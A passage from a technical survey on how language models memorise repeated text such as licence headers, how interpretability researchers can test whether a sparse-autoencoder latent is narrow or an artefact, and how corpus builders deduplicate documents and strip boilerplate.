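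Unusual texts had the highest scores in RealNews. An old press report in capital letters scored 0.65 and a soup recipe 0.58. A report about a suspended Texas student scored 0.28. Two articles about stock options, which share a template but differ in the company and figures, scored only 0.04 each. In C4, pages from a website with one templated page per US postcode also scored very low.

The low scores for templated text follow from the sampling. Suppose that a document has $k$ near-identical copies elsewhere in the corpus. A model that trains on a random quarter of the documents, without this one, misses all the copies with probability

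$$0.75^k$$

If each model trains on a random quarter of the documents, the chance that its training data contains no copy of a text is 75% when there is one copy, 5.6% when there are ten, and about 3 in 10 trillion when there are 100. The score for a document is the difference in accuracy on it between models trained with that document and models trained without it. With 100 copies, models in the first group train on an average of 26 copies and models in the second on 25. Their accuracy will be almost the same, so the score will be close to zero even if both groups can reproduce the text perfectly. Among roughly 38,000 RealNews documents with at least one near-duplicate, the correlation between the score and the number of near-duplicates was −0.39.

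Zhang and colleagues wanted this result because they were looking for rare information and needed to filter out common phrases. They compare the distinction to the one psychologists draw between episodic memory (of particular events) and semantic memory (of general knowledge), and would like models to have only semantic memory. A licence header fits neither category well, because knowledge of it is widely shared, like a fact, but consists of exact wording, like the memory of one document.

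A score near zero can also mean that a text is too hard for the models to learn. Some badly formatted documents scored low because even models trained on them predicted them poorly. Someone applying the measure to a licence would therefore have to check the average accuracy of models trained with the document and of models trained without it. High accuracy in both groups would suggest that the models had learned the text from other copies, and low accuracy in both would suggest that they had never learned it.

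The same method can measure how much one document helps a model predict another. In RealNews, the strongest effects came from near-identical pairs, such as the same article at two web addresses. Pairs of templated texts had weak effects because the effect was spread across many similar documents. For the same reason, a single copy of the Apache header would presumably have almost no measurable influence on how well a model predicts another copy.

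### Removing every copy

One could repair the definition by removing all the copies at once. Another participant in the 2023 discussion suggested leaving out every document that contains a particular string, such as a Bible quotation. The participant also noticed that leaving out every document about frogs, including those without the word "frog", would test whether the model can generalise to a new topic. Memorisation and generalisation then become the two ends of a scale. If a very simple rule picks out a small set of documents, and removing them from training ruins the model's performance on them, the model had memorised them. The set must be small because a rule such as "every document with the word 'the'" is also simple, and removing those documents would ruin performance on almost everything.

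By this standard, a model has memorised the Apache header. The rule "every file with the words 'Licensed under the Apache License'" is simple and selects a small part of a typical corpus. Removing those files should also change the model's predictions of the header enough to see with a few models instead of 400. But it also removes the programs below the headers, so the new model would have less code to learn from. Another suggestion in the discussion avoids this by keeping the documents and skipping the weight updates for the repeated tokens. The model can still read the header but never learns to predict it.

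Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, remove every copy of a string and also discount whatever the model could have worked out from the rest of the language. They illustrate the idea with an English speaker and a German speaker who both learn a German paragraph by heart. The German speaker could have guessed many of the words anyway, so less of that person's recall comes from memorisation. Their measure, contextual memorisation, is

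$$\mathrm{mem}^{\mathrm{ctx}}(s,e) = \frac{\ell^{*}(s) - \ell_e(s)}{\ell^{*}(s)}$$

where $\ell_e(s)$ is the model's loss on string $s$ after $e$ passes through the training data. The term $\ell^{*}(s)$ is the lowest loss that a second model, trained without $s$, reaches on that string at any point. The score is zero until the first model's loss falls below $\ell^{*}(s)$.

The lowest loss matters because the second model first improves on $s$ as it learns the language and then gets worse as it memorises other strings. Suppose the first model's loss on $s$ is 0.5 nats. The second model's loss at the same point in training is 1.0, but its lowest was 0.8. A loss-based counterfactual score would be (1.0 − 0.5)/1.0, or 0.5, and the contextual score would be (0.8 − 0.5)/0.8, or 0.375. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the contextual score is never higher than the counterfactual one.

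Most tests of the measures used artificial languages with known grammars. In one experiment, the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B was trained on data that included three strings of different frequency. Judged by a fixed loss threshold of 0.2, the model appeared to memorise the most common string after 6 passes through the data, the next after 10 and the rarest after 12. The contextual and counterfactual measures gave the reverse order. A common string in such a language follows the most common grammatical rules, so the model can learn to predict it from other strings.

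That reversal probably doesn't apply to licences. The Apache header is common because people copy it, and its wording is not especially likely as English. If a model's lowest loss on the header were 2 nats per token without any copies and its loss with them were 0.01, the contextual score would be 0.995. Parts of the header would score lower, such as the warranty disclaimer, which a model could partly predict from similar disclaimers in other licences.

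### The definitions applied to four texts

The four texts in this table all recur many times. The entries are predictions from the definitions, since nobody has measured these texts this way.

| Text | Loss higher on test copies? | Score when one document is removed | Score when all copies are removed | Help with other text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apache header | No | Near zero | High, but lower for the disclaimer | Some, in other licences |
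| Bible verse | No | Near zero | Fairly high, since other translations remain | Some, in sermons and literary allusions |
| Wedding-design spam | No | Near zero | High | Hardly any |
| "Once upon a time" | No | Near zero | Hard to interpret | A good deal, because it announces a fairy tale |

The train–test comparison and the removal of one document give the same result for all four, so neither test can distinguish the spam from the scripture. Removing all copies shows that the model can't learn the exact wording without seeing it, but the result is the same for the spam and the licence. Another difficulty is that so many children's stories begin with "Once upon a time" that removing every document with the phrase would also remove much of what the model learns about stories.

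The last column comes closest to what people usually mean when they object to a feature. Recognising "Once upon a time" can help a model predict a princess or a wolf, and perhaps a happy ending, whereas recognising the wedding passage only helps it predict the rest of that passage.

### Three separate objections

The word "spurious" can cover three objections to a feature, and each needs its own evidence.

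A feature may be corpus-specific, meaning that it reflects how someone collected the training data and would be of little use on other text. It may be narrow, meaning that it helps predict only one string. Or it may be an artefact, meaning that it is a latent produced by the interpretability tool and corresponds to nothing the model learned. The working definition of a spurious feature so far concerns narrowness.

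The objections don't imply one another. A feature for the Apache header may be narrow without being corpus-specific, because programmers will keep adding the header to new files. A feature for cookie notices in any wording would be specific to the web but fairly general within it. A latent for the wedding passage would probably be both narrow and corpus-specific, but it could still correspond to something real in the model.

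A developer can deal with a corpus-specific feature by changing the training data, or may leave a narrow one alone if it takes up little of the model's capacity. The developer learns nothing about the model from an artefact, so the remedy is a better tool.

Artefacts are hard to rule out because a licence activates several general features at once. Olah noted that telling whether a model is using a special case requires distinguishing the direction of a data-point feature from an unusual combination of ordinary features. This is easy in the two-dimensional toy model, but in Pythia-70M the features for "legal language", "code comment" and "start of file" might together point in much the same direction as a dedicated Apache licence feature would.

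### How repeated text misleads measurements of memorisation

Boilerplate can make it look as if a model has memorised a document that it never saw. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. They moved along each book ten characters at a time, took about 100 tokens at each stop, gave the model the first 50 and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly:

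$$p = \prod_{t=51}^{100} p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{t-1})$$

A passage counted as extracted if $p$ was at least 0.1%, which requires a geometric mean probability of about 87% per token. This is a demanding test for most prose. A probability of 90% for every token gives a $p$ of only about 0.5%.

A standard copyright notice would easily pass the test. If the model gives each token a probability of 99%, then $p$ is about 61%. The notice would also pass in a book published after the model's training, because the model could have learned it from thousands of other books. The notice is memorised text, but the test would attribute it to the wrong book. The test would also count the notice several times because the windows overlap. A notice of 130 tokens and 600 characters contains about 14 complete windows.

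This could matter a lot for a book with only a dozen extracted passages, if all of them came from the copyright page, but it hardly matters for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, which Cooper and colleagues recovered almost in full from Llama 3.1 70B.

The opposite mistake is to treat predictable text as memorised. Stanford AI Lab's *What is verbatim memorization?* describes a model that wrote out the full names of two liver enzymes exactly as they appeared in a passage that occurred once in its training data. The article calls this apparent memorisation from a single exposure an illusion, and proposes checking a model trained on the same corpus without the passage and its duplicates. If that model produces the same words, it can't have copied them from the passage.

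This check depends on what counts as a duplicate. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* notes that Llama 3's developers looked for shared sequences of eight tokens. By that rule, any two programs with the same licence header overlap, but matching whole documents would miss the shared header.

### How it misleads the study of features

Researchers usually interpret a latent by reading the passages on which it is most active. In a corpus with many copies of one header, those passages may all be copies of that header. Suppose a latent responds equally to every legal disclaimer, and 99% of the disclaimers in the sample are Apache headers. The chance that the top 20 examples are all Apache headers is $0.99^{20}$, or about 82%. A person or language model reading them would reasonably but wrongly label the latent "references to the Apache License".

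Researchers call this kind of error an interpretability illusion. An explanation seems clear on one body of text but fails on a broader one. Olah once looked only at arithmetic expressions to study how language models do arithmetic, and quickly found interesting patterns. But the explanation failed on the full range of training text, because the components that seemed to do arithmetic were doing other things, often most of the time.

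A latent can seem to have a clear meaning within one document that doesn't carry over to others. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied latents that are active on more than 10% of tokens. In one text, a pair of these latents in Google's Gemma 2 2B seemed to separate facts about casinos from the search for a buyer. In another, the same pair seemed to separate healthcare from a press conference. The researchers strengthened each latent in turn while the model continued a text, then asked a language model to judge which latent the continuation matched. The judge couldn't decide in 4% of cases when it had examples from the same text, compared with 71% when the examples came from other texts.

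An autoencoder can also find easily described latents in a model that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers and trained sparse autoencoders on the resulting activations. They had another language model describe a sample of latents from the examples that activated each one most strongly, then scored each description by how well it predicted where the latent was active. In many settings, latents from the random models scored about as well as those from the trained ones. The gap was wider for Pythia-70M, where the random versions scored lower, than for Pythia-6.9B.

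Token identity explains much of this. A network with random weights still maps the word "license" to the same vector every time and partly preserves that vector from layer to layer, so an autoencoder can learn a latent for the word. When Heap and colleagues replaced the vector at each occurrence with fresh random noise, the scores fell to near chance.

They also measured how many different tokens a latent responds to. If $q_t$ is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token $t$, the entropy is

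$$H = -\sum_t q_t \ln q_t$$

This entropy is zero for a latent that responds to a single token and 4.1 for one that responds equally to 60 different tokens. In trained models, the average entropy rose in later layers. In random models, it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way, which suggests that their latents kept responding to only one or a few tokens.

Boilerplate may be an exception to that pattern. Any network with fixed weights, trained or not, gives the same activations for the same input. Thousands of copies of a header therefore produce thousands of nearly identical activation vectors at each position, differing only slightly with the text before the header. An autoencoder could reduce its error by giving this cluster a latent, even in a random network. Heap and colleagues did not look at licences, but this possibility makes a random network an especially useful control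 for repeated text.

The text used to train a dictionary also biases which latents it contains. A dictionary trained on novels could lack a latent for licence text that one trained on code would have, even if both were trained on activations from the same model.

### Four tests on the text

The Apache latent in Pythia-70M, number 25173, is a good example to test because its only description is an automatically generated label. The easiest tests change the text but not the model.

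A researcher can first collect the latent's strongest activations from a large sample and merge near-identical passages, keeping one example from each group and recording the group's size. The next step is to add examples with medium and weak activations. If 500 strong examples shrink to one Apache license header, they amount to one piece of evidence and can't show whether the latent is narrow. If merging also leaves a court opinion and a forum argument about open-source licensing, the latent is broader than its label.

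The next test is to change the corpus by running the model on code with headers, the same code without them, web prose, contracts and other software licences. The activation rate on each matters more than the top examples. For example, the latent might be active on 90% of header tokens and one in 10,000 other tokens. Headers would then account for 82% of its activity in a code corpus where they make up 0.05% of tokens, but only 31% in a web corpus where they make up 0.005%. The latent would look like a licence detector only in the code corpus, even though it behaves the same way in both.

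A latent that is active in other legal text is not specific to one header. If it is active only on Apache headers, it may be narrow, but it is not necessarily specific to the training corpus. One can test this on headers from repositories created after The Pile. If the latent is still active and useful there, the pattern it detects exists outside that corpus.

The third test is to edit the header by changing one word at a time, moving the line breaks, swapping the comment marks and replacing sentences with paraphrases. If an exact-match feature of the kind Olah described needs the last six tokens to match, changing one token should stop it from firing at that position and the next five, after which it should fire again. A feature for the word "License" should stop firing only where that word is missing. A feature for the topic of licensing should keep firing after most edits, including a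 full paraphrase.

Finally, write a licence that nobody has published. It should grant and restrict the same things in new words, under an invented name. Combining the old and new wording with the old and new names separates three explanations that the original header can't distinguish:

| Text | Exact-match feature | Feature for the word "Apache" | General licence feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original header | Active | Active at the name | Active |
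| Original wording, invented name | Active except around the name | Silent | Active |
| New wording, "Apache" as the name | Silent | Active at the name | Active |
| New wording, invented name | Silent | Silent | Active |
| Article about Apache helicopters | Silent | Active at the name | Silent |

A general software licence feature should also not activate on a matched text that contains no licence, such as a public library's borrowing rules. If it does, "permission" or "formal rules" may be a better label than "software licence".

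Researchers willing to train new models could also insert an invented licence into 10, 1,000 or 100,000 training files and find how many copies it takes for a latent for it to appear. Because the licence is invented, they would know that every copy came from their own insertion. Developers have already trained pairs of models that differ in whether the training data contains inserted book passages, biographies or test questions.

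### Two controls and an ablation

The text tests show when a latent is active, but not whether training created what it detects. A researcher can check this by randomising the weights of Pythia-70M and training a dictionary of the same size on the same text. Heap and colleagues kept the mean and variance of each weight matrix the same as in the trained model, which makes the comparison fairer than using the model's original random weights. The researcher can then find the latent in the random model's dictionary that best separates Apache headers from other text, and test it with the same edits.

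If the random model's latent does as well as latent 25173, the text tests provide no evidence of learning, because the similarity of the repeated input could explain the result. If the best random latent is active only on "Apache" or "License", while latent 25173 is also active on words such as "the" and "under" inside a header, training has probably added something. The comparison needs several random models, since any one could do unusually well or badly.

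A second control checks whether the latent is an artifact of the autoencoder's training. To test very active latents this way, Sun and colleagues removed the latents' directions from the model's activations and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. The new autoencoder learned very few such latents. Removing the same number of ordinary latents did not have this effect. Sun and colleagues concluded that the very active latents reflected something in the activations.

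To test the Apache latent, one would remove its direction, retrain, and look for a new latent that responds to the header. If none appears, the original direction carried most of the header-specific signal. If one appears in a different direction, the original latent captured only part of a signal spread over several directions. Neither result shows that the model uses the signal, and a random network could also pass this test.

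Ablation, meaning the subtraction of the latent's contribution that Bricken and colleagues used, shows whether the model relies on the latent. Compare the loss before and after on a set of texts $S$:

$$\Delta(S) = L_{\text{ablated}}(S) - L_{\text{original}}(S)$$

The subtraction should start from the original activations, because starting from the autoencoder's reconstruction would add the errors of the whole dictionary to the result. Useful sets of text include unaltered Apache headers, edited headers, the invented licence, other licences, contracts, code and ordinary prose. Repeating the measurement with unrelated latents that have similar activation rates and strengths gives a baseline.

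If the loss rises only on Apache headers, the latent fits the working definition of spurious. If it also rises on the invented licence, the latent is a generalising feature whose label is too specific. The result could also differ between tokens. For example, a latent that helps predict "Version 2.0" in the header but nothing in the disclaimer detects a licence name rather than the whole text.

If removing the latent doesn't increase the loss on any text, the result is harder to interpret. The latent might be an artefact, or the model might have other ways to predict the header. The feature may be split across several latents, so the next step is to remove all the licence latents in the same dictionary together. If the loss then rises sharply, several latents contribute to the prediction. If it still doesn't change, the model probably relies on components outside that layer.

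A small increase on ordinary prose doesn't prove that the feature is general. In the experiment by Ghosal and colleagues, removing the repeated stories also damaged predictions of new ones. An increase should count as evidence of a general feature only if it exceeds the baseline and occurs on text with some connection to licences.

A latent's small effects on ordinary text can add up because ordinary text is so common. Suppose removing the latent raises the loss by 0.5 nats on each header token and by 0.0001 nats, 5,000 times less, on every other token. If headers make up 0.05% of the corpus, they add 0.00025 nats to the average loss and all other text adds about 0.0001. About 71% of the latent's benefit therefore comes from the headers and 29% from other text. Whether the latent helps little with other text depends on whether one counts the benefit per token or over the whole corpus, so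 a researcher who calls it spurious should say which measure they used.

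## Removing duplicate documents

Developers can remove much repeated text before training. They usually start by comparing whole documents, which catches re-crawled pages and copied files but misses licence headers repeated across different programs.

### Exact hashing

A hash function turns a text of any length into a number of fixed length. Identical texts get the same number, and with a good function different texts almost never do. A program can therefore remove duplicates by grouping documents with the same number and keeping one from each group. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open language model, used this method to remove 67% of 38.7 billion web pages.

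*K2-V2* (2025), a report on another open model, describes a variant called a Bloom filter. The filter is a long row of bits that all start at zero, and the hashes of each document point to several positions in the row. If all those bits are already 1, the program discards the document as a copy. Otherwise it sets them to 1 and keeps the document. The filter needs a fixed amount of memory, but it sometimes discards a new document because earlier ones set the same bits. K2-V2's developers accepted an error rate of one in 1,000 and reduced 48.8 billion documents to 40.2 billion.

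Both methods miss a copy with a new date or one extra space.

### MinHash

Developers of new corpora still use MinHash, a method from 1997, to find near-duplicates. It first turns each document into the set of its overlapping word sequences, often five words long. The similarity $s$ of two documents is the Jaccard similarity of their sets. Ten billion documents form about $5\times10^{19}$ pairs, far too many to compare one by one, so MinHash reduces each document to a short signature.

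To get one number in the signature, the program applies a hash function to every sequence in the document and keeps the smallest result. Among all the sequences in two documents $A$ and $B$, each is equally likely to have the smallest hash. The documents get the same number only if that sequence occurs in both, so

$$P(\text{same number}) = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|} = s$$

The program repeats this with many hash functions. It then cuts each signature into $b$ bands of $r$ numbers and looks for documents that agree on a whole band, which it can do by sorting. Two documents agree on a given band with probability $s^r$ and disagree on every band with probability $(1-s^r)^b$. They therefore match with probability

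$$P(\text{match}) = 1-(1-s^r)^b$$

As Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues explain in *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), the FineWeb corpus used 14 bands of 8. At a similarity of 0.75, one band agrees with probability $0.75^8$, or 0.10. All 14 bands disagree with probability $0.90^{14}$, or 0.23, so the documents match 77% of the time. The corpus in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) used 450 bands of 20:

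| Similarity | Match with 14 bands of 8 | Match with 450 bands of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 0.00003% | Practically never |
| 0.50 | 5% | 0.04% |
| 0.70 | 56% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 76% |
| 0.80 | 92% | 99.5% |
| 0.85 | 98.8% | Over 99.9% |

The larger signature gives a sharper cut-off but takes 80 times as many hashes.

Finally, the program links matching documents into clusters and keeps one document from each. If A and B both match C, all three join the same cluster, even if A and B don't match each other. Some developers check the matches before clustering. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) counts a pair as a match only if the similarity estimated from their full signatures is at least 0.8. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes checking matches by edit distance, the number of token changes needed to turn one document into the other.

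### Why licence headers remain

If two programs each have 1,000 distinct word sequences and share only a 200-sequence licence, their similarity is 200/1,800, or 0.11. With 14 bands of 8, about one in three million such pairs would match. The licence would have to make up about 81% of each program for an even chance of a match.

A looser setting would find the overlap, but it would also wrongly delete one of the two programs along with its header. Fourteen bands of one hash each would match these two files 81% of the time. Wang and colleagues give the risk of such deletions as a reason not to lower the threshold.

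Jaccard similarity also misses a short text inside a long one. If a 1,000-sequence essay is reprinted in a 10,000-sequence collection, the similarity between the two is only 0.1. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) reports that MinHash removed just 418 of 298,102 documents from a corpus of pre-1918 Polish books and newspapers. In a later test, about 6% of a sample of 2,944 documents still had at least half their content in the training documents. This overlap probably comes mainly from reprints, not boilerplate.

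Document matching does work on boilerplate that fills a whole page. According to *K2-V2*, clusters of 1,000 or more documents usually contain templated text such as disclaimers and terms and conditions. *Zyda-2* (2024) found repeated advertisements and licence agreement templates in large clusters. It also found a cluster of nearly a million documents, apparently advertisements, in the DCLM corpus, even though DCLM's developers had already removed duplicates.

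DCLM's developers had deduplicated ten parts of the corpus separately, but that alone would leave only about ten copies of each page, so the matching rule is a more likely cause of the remaining duplicates. *DataComp-LM* (2024), the paper on DCLM, notes that corpora deduplicated with a Bloom filter still contain many documents that MinHash counts as duplicates. Splitting a corpus can also leave many duplicates. In the same paper, the researchers deduplicated their own version of RefinedWeb in 16 parts, and a single pass over the whole would have removed another 45% of the documents.

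### How much altered copies add to memorisation

Near-duplicates that remain after deduplication can still help a model memorise a passage. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* measures this effect with 200 generated passages of 100 tokens. The researchers tossed a coin for each passage to decide whether to include it in training. They put ten versions of each included passage, the original and nine altered copies, at random places in a public-domain book. They then trained existing models on the books and tested how well the models' loss distinguished included passages from excluded ones.

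Other runs used between one and ten exact copies. By comparing the results, the researchers could express the value of one altered copy as a fraction of an exact copy:

| Alteration | Value of one altered copy |
|---|---|
| One random token inserted between blocks of 20 | 0.83 |
| Ten random tokens inserted between blocks of 20 | 0.70 |
| 10% of tokens replaced | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| 10% of token pairs in reverse order | 0.53 |
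| Paraphrase by a language model | 0.13 to 0.34 |
| Half of the tokens replaced | 0.13 to 0.19 |

The paper's headline figure of 0.8 is therefore near the top of the range and applies only to light changes. *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024), an earlier version of the work, includes the closest test to licence headers that differ only in year and owner. The altered copies in that test had four of their 100 tokens replaced. The test for memorisation, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, scored 0.90 with ten exact copies, 0.87 with the altered ones and 0.59 with a single copy. Headers with different owners probably reinforce each other almost as strongly as exact copies do, although neither version tested a licence.

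Altered copies are common even after deduplication. SlimPajama, a 2023 corpus, was deduplicated with MinHash, but more than 700,000 of its sequences still occurred at least 1,000 times. The researchers chose 100 sequences with about 1,000 exact copies each and searched 5% of the corpus for variants. Scaled up to the whole corpus, their results imply that the average sequence had about 4,000 further copies within 14 edits. If each counts as 0.6 of an exact copy, they add the equivalent of 2,400, more than the number of exact copies. This assumes that values measured with ten copies also hold for thousands. One example was a series of Wikipedia articles on French communes, which follow a template and differ in the name and a few facts.

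### Removing documents with similar meaning

MinHash compares wording, so it misses translations and most paraphrases. A developer can find these by using a neural network to turn each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. A program then removes documents whose embeddings are too close together. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 method called D4 that used embeddings to remove duplicates and to choose a varied subset of the rest, which sped up training.

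Removing similar documents can discard information, because they may contain different facts. *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* (2022) compared an embedding method with hashing on two parts of C4. Among news articles, the embedding method produced 27 clusters of more than 1,000 texts each, and hashing produced none. Another seven large clusters came from Google Patents. The texts in these clusters tended to follow templates, as with litigation notices that each name a different patent. The researchers did not regard the clusters as errors. They thought such text might harm training, but that developers sometimes want a model to learn a template.

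A suitable threshold may also depend on the size of the corpus. Kazdan and colleagues computed embeddings for 192 million educational pages from an already deduplicated part of FineWeb. In samples of more than about 10 million pages, the typical distance from a page to its nearest neighbour shrank faster than expected from the trend in smaller samples. In a corpus of synthetic text, the distances began to shrink faster at about a tenth of that size. A fixed threshold would therefore remove a larger share of a larger corpus.

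Embeddings are unlikely to solve the licence header problem. A long program's embedding presumably reflects mainly what the program does, so two unrelated programs would have embeddings that are far apart even if they shared a header. Mosaic Memory also suggests, based on the low values for paraphrases, that matching wording more strictly might improve training more than matching meaning. However, it tested models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, and Kazdan and colleagues' gradient measurements suggest that shared meaning matters more in larger models.

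Another option is to keep similar documents but give them less weight. Gan and colleagues describe SoftDedup, a 2024 method that does this, as a way to avoid the information loss that deletion can cause.

### The two versions of Pythia

EleutherAI trained GPT-NeoX-20B on The Pile without further deduplication. In *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), the team explained that it lacked the resources for large tests and had seen no noticeable effect in small ones. It also pointed out that nobody who reported a benefit from deduplication had released models to demonstrate it. EleutherAI then released such models in *Pythia* (2023). They come in eight sizes, with one version of each trained on The Pile and another on a copy deduplicated with MinHash.

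*Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) found that models trained on deduplicated text memorised only slightly less of their training data.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because the deduplicated models also trained on repeated text. Both versions trained on about 300 billion tokens, but the deduplicated Pile has only 207 billion. As *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) points out, the deduplicated models therefore went through their corpus about 1.45 times. A document with two copies in The Pile appears twice during training on the original corpus and 1.45 times on average during training on the deduplicated one. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) notes that the second pass contains the same documents but not necessarily the same training sequences.

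Deduplication may even have increased the number of exposures to licence headers. If every file with a certain header survives deduplication, the deduplicated model is trained on that header 1.45 times as often as the non-deduplicated model. If deduplication removes 31% of those files, the same share as for the corpus as a whole, both models are trained on it about equally often. Similar numbers of licence latents in the two models would therefore be weak evidence about the effect of a real reduction in headers.

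### Deduplicating across crawls

Penedo and colleagues ran larger tests for FineWeb, starting from 96 crawls with 36 trillion tokens after basic filtering. They first removed duplicates across all the crawls, working from the newest to the oldest. This left 4 trillion tokens and removed up to 90% of the oldest crawls. They then trained models with 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens. Models trained on the deduplicated data scored little better than those trained on data with all its duplicates, and far below one trained on RefinedWeb. When the researchers deduplicated each crawl separately, they kept 20 trillion tokens, and the resulting model matched the one trained on RefinedWeb.

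To find out why, they trained one model on the 31 billion tokens that deduplication had kept from a 2013 crawl, and another on text it had removed from the same crawl. The model trained on the removed text performed better. The kept text contained more advertisements, lists of keywords and badly formatted pages.

This can happen because useful pages often stay online for years. Suppose each of 96 crawls contains the same 90 useful pages and 10 new junk pages. Deduplicating each crawl separately leaves 10% junk. Deduplicating across all of them leaves 90 useful pages and 960 junk pages, or 91% junk.

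Penedo and colleagues suggest that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from removing clusters of hundreds of thousands of documents, and that removing clusters of fewer than about 100 can do harm. Whole-page boilerplate often forms these very large clusters. Even if a login notice occurs a million times, deduplicating each crawl separately leaves at most about 96 copies, if the copies all match. The researchers also tried adding lighter methods after the per-crawl deduplication, such as keeping one page per web address or removing repeated lines, but each made the models worse.

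The tests are better evidence about which pages to keep than about the effect of repeating them. A page with 100 copies in the 20 trillion tokens appears fewer than twice, on average, in a sample of 350 billion, whereas training on the whole corpus would include all 100 copies. Penedo and colleagues similarly simulated 100 identical crawls and found hardly any repeats in small samples.

Removing duplicates across crawls can help once a filter has removed the junk. *Primus* (2025) selected cybersecurity pages from FineWeb, and deduplication shrank the highest-scoring 1.21 billion tokens to 0.23 billion. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the deduplicated text did clearly better on cybersecurity questions than one trained on a random sample of the same size from the original selection.

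### Corpora that keep the duplicate counts

For several newer corpora, developers avoid choosing between the two approaches by deduplicating broadly and then deliberately repeating selected documents. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) removed duplicates from its multilingual corpus across all crawls within each language, but recorded the size of each cluster of duplicates. It then checked how many documents of each cluster size its quality filters rejected. In French, the filters rejected an above-average share of both the pages that occurred once and the most repeated pages. The pattern was similar in most of the other languages checked.

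They used these rejection rates to set weights. Documents from the cluster size with the lowest rejection rate appear ten times in training, those from sizes with above-average rates appear once, and the rest fall in between. Suppose the filters reject 60% of all documents and 40% of those from the cluster size with the lowest rate. With linear interpolation, a cluster size with a 50% rejection rate gets a weight of 5.5. In tests on nine languages, this reweighting generally improved the models, including in languages where deduplication alone had done little.

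K2-V2 weights documents by the number of copies alone. A web document with a few copies gets a weight of 3, and one with more than 1,000 gets 10. This favours the largest clusters, which usually contain disclaimers and similar templates, according to the same report. The effect is probably small, since a weight of 10 is still far below the original count and these clusters make up less than 0.01% of the training mix in the report's data table. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), which describes a corpus of European Portuguese, caps the weights of very large clusters because they are likely to be spam or boilerplate.

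| Corpus or model | How the developers find duplicates | What they do with the copies |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb2 | MinHash across all crawls, by language | Repeat documents up to ten times, guided by filter results |
| *K2-V2* | Bloom filter, then MinHash | Repeat documents more often if they had more copies |
| *Olmo 3* | Exact hashing, then MinHash in 32 parts | Ignore the counts and later repeat high-quality documents |
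| *Fine PT-PT Web* | MinHash within each collection | Supply weights that rise with the count up to a cap |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | Exact hashing, MinHash, then edit distance | Keep the copy with the higher rank for source and quality |

Newer software mostly changes the search for near-duplicates. *FOLD* (2026) describes a system for growing corpora that compares each new document with only a limited set of likely neighbours, but still judges them by Jaccard similarity. It would therefore also leave in place a header shared by two different programs. Sampling weights apply to whole documents too, so if a developer repeats a page ten times, its footer and cookie notice also enter training ten times.

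## Removing repeated passages within documents

Methods that keep or delete whole documents leave shared headers and footers in the documents they keep, but developers can remove this text at other stages. One example of such a document is a web page with a menu, a cookie notice, a 600-word article on bicycle repair, a "3 likes" counter and a copyright footer. Another is a 1,000-token program that begins with a 130-token Apache licence header.

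### Extracting the main text

The web page first goes through an extraction program, but the source file does not. Many extractors split the HTML into blocks and judge each block by simple measurements such as text density, which is roughly the number of words per line, and link density, which is the share of words in links. A 12-word menu made entirely of links has a link density of 1. An 80-word paragraph with four linked words has a link density of 0.05, and so does a 40-word cookie notice with two linked words. Because the notice also consists of full sentences, these measurements may not separate it from the article.

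Boilerpipe (Kohlschütter and colleagues, 2010) feeds such measurements to decision trees. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) describes three later programs. JusText uses rules about block length, link density and the frequency of stopwords such as "the", which are common in sentences and rare in menus. Trafilatura also uses rules, but is designed to keep lists, tables and comments, and can fall back on jusText. Resiliparse applies simple rules about HTML tags and text patterns, and is very fast.

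No extractor removes all the boilerplate and keeps all the content. The *WCXB* benchmark (2026) checks whether each extractor's output includes the required passages and leaves out the boilerplate. Resiliparse kept 74.5% of the required passages but let in 22.8% of the boilerplate. Goose3 let in only 2.4% of the boilerplate but missed half the required passages.

These differences have had little effect on models' general test scores. Li and colleagues ran three extractors on the same pages, applied the same filters and deduplication, and trained models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. No extractor was consistently best. Over three runs each at the smaller size, models trained on Resiliparse's text averaged 28.3 and those trained on Trafilatura's averaged 28.6, a difference well within the variation between runs. The choice of extractor had more effect on which pages passed the filters,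 since 61% of the pages that passed did so with only one of the three. It also affected how well models learned from tables, which jusText generally deletes. After training on pages with many tables, a model scored 11.9% on questions about tables when the pages were extracted with Resiliparse and 1.6% when they were extracted with jusText.

Using a good text extractor seems to matter more than which good extractor is used. *AICC* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the DCLM corpus developers tested Resiliparse and Trafilatura, and both raised scores on the exam-style test MMLU by at least 2.5 points over Common Crawl's own plain-text files, which keep menus and advertisements.

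Ma and colleagues trained a small language model to label each block of a page as main content or other material. Models trained on the text it extracted averaged 50.82% on 13 benchmarks, compared with 49.74% for models trained on Trafilatura's output. Better removal of boilerplate may explain only part of the gain, because the new extractor also preserved code and formulas much better. To save computation, they grouped pages built from the same template, ran the labeling model on one page per group and turned its decisions into rules for the rest. This reduced 300 billion pages to 1.2 billion groups, so the labeling model processed only 0.4% of the pages.

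### Rules for lines and phrases

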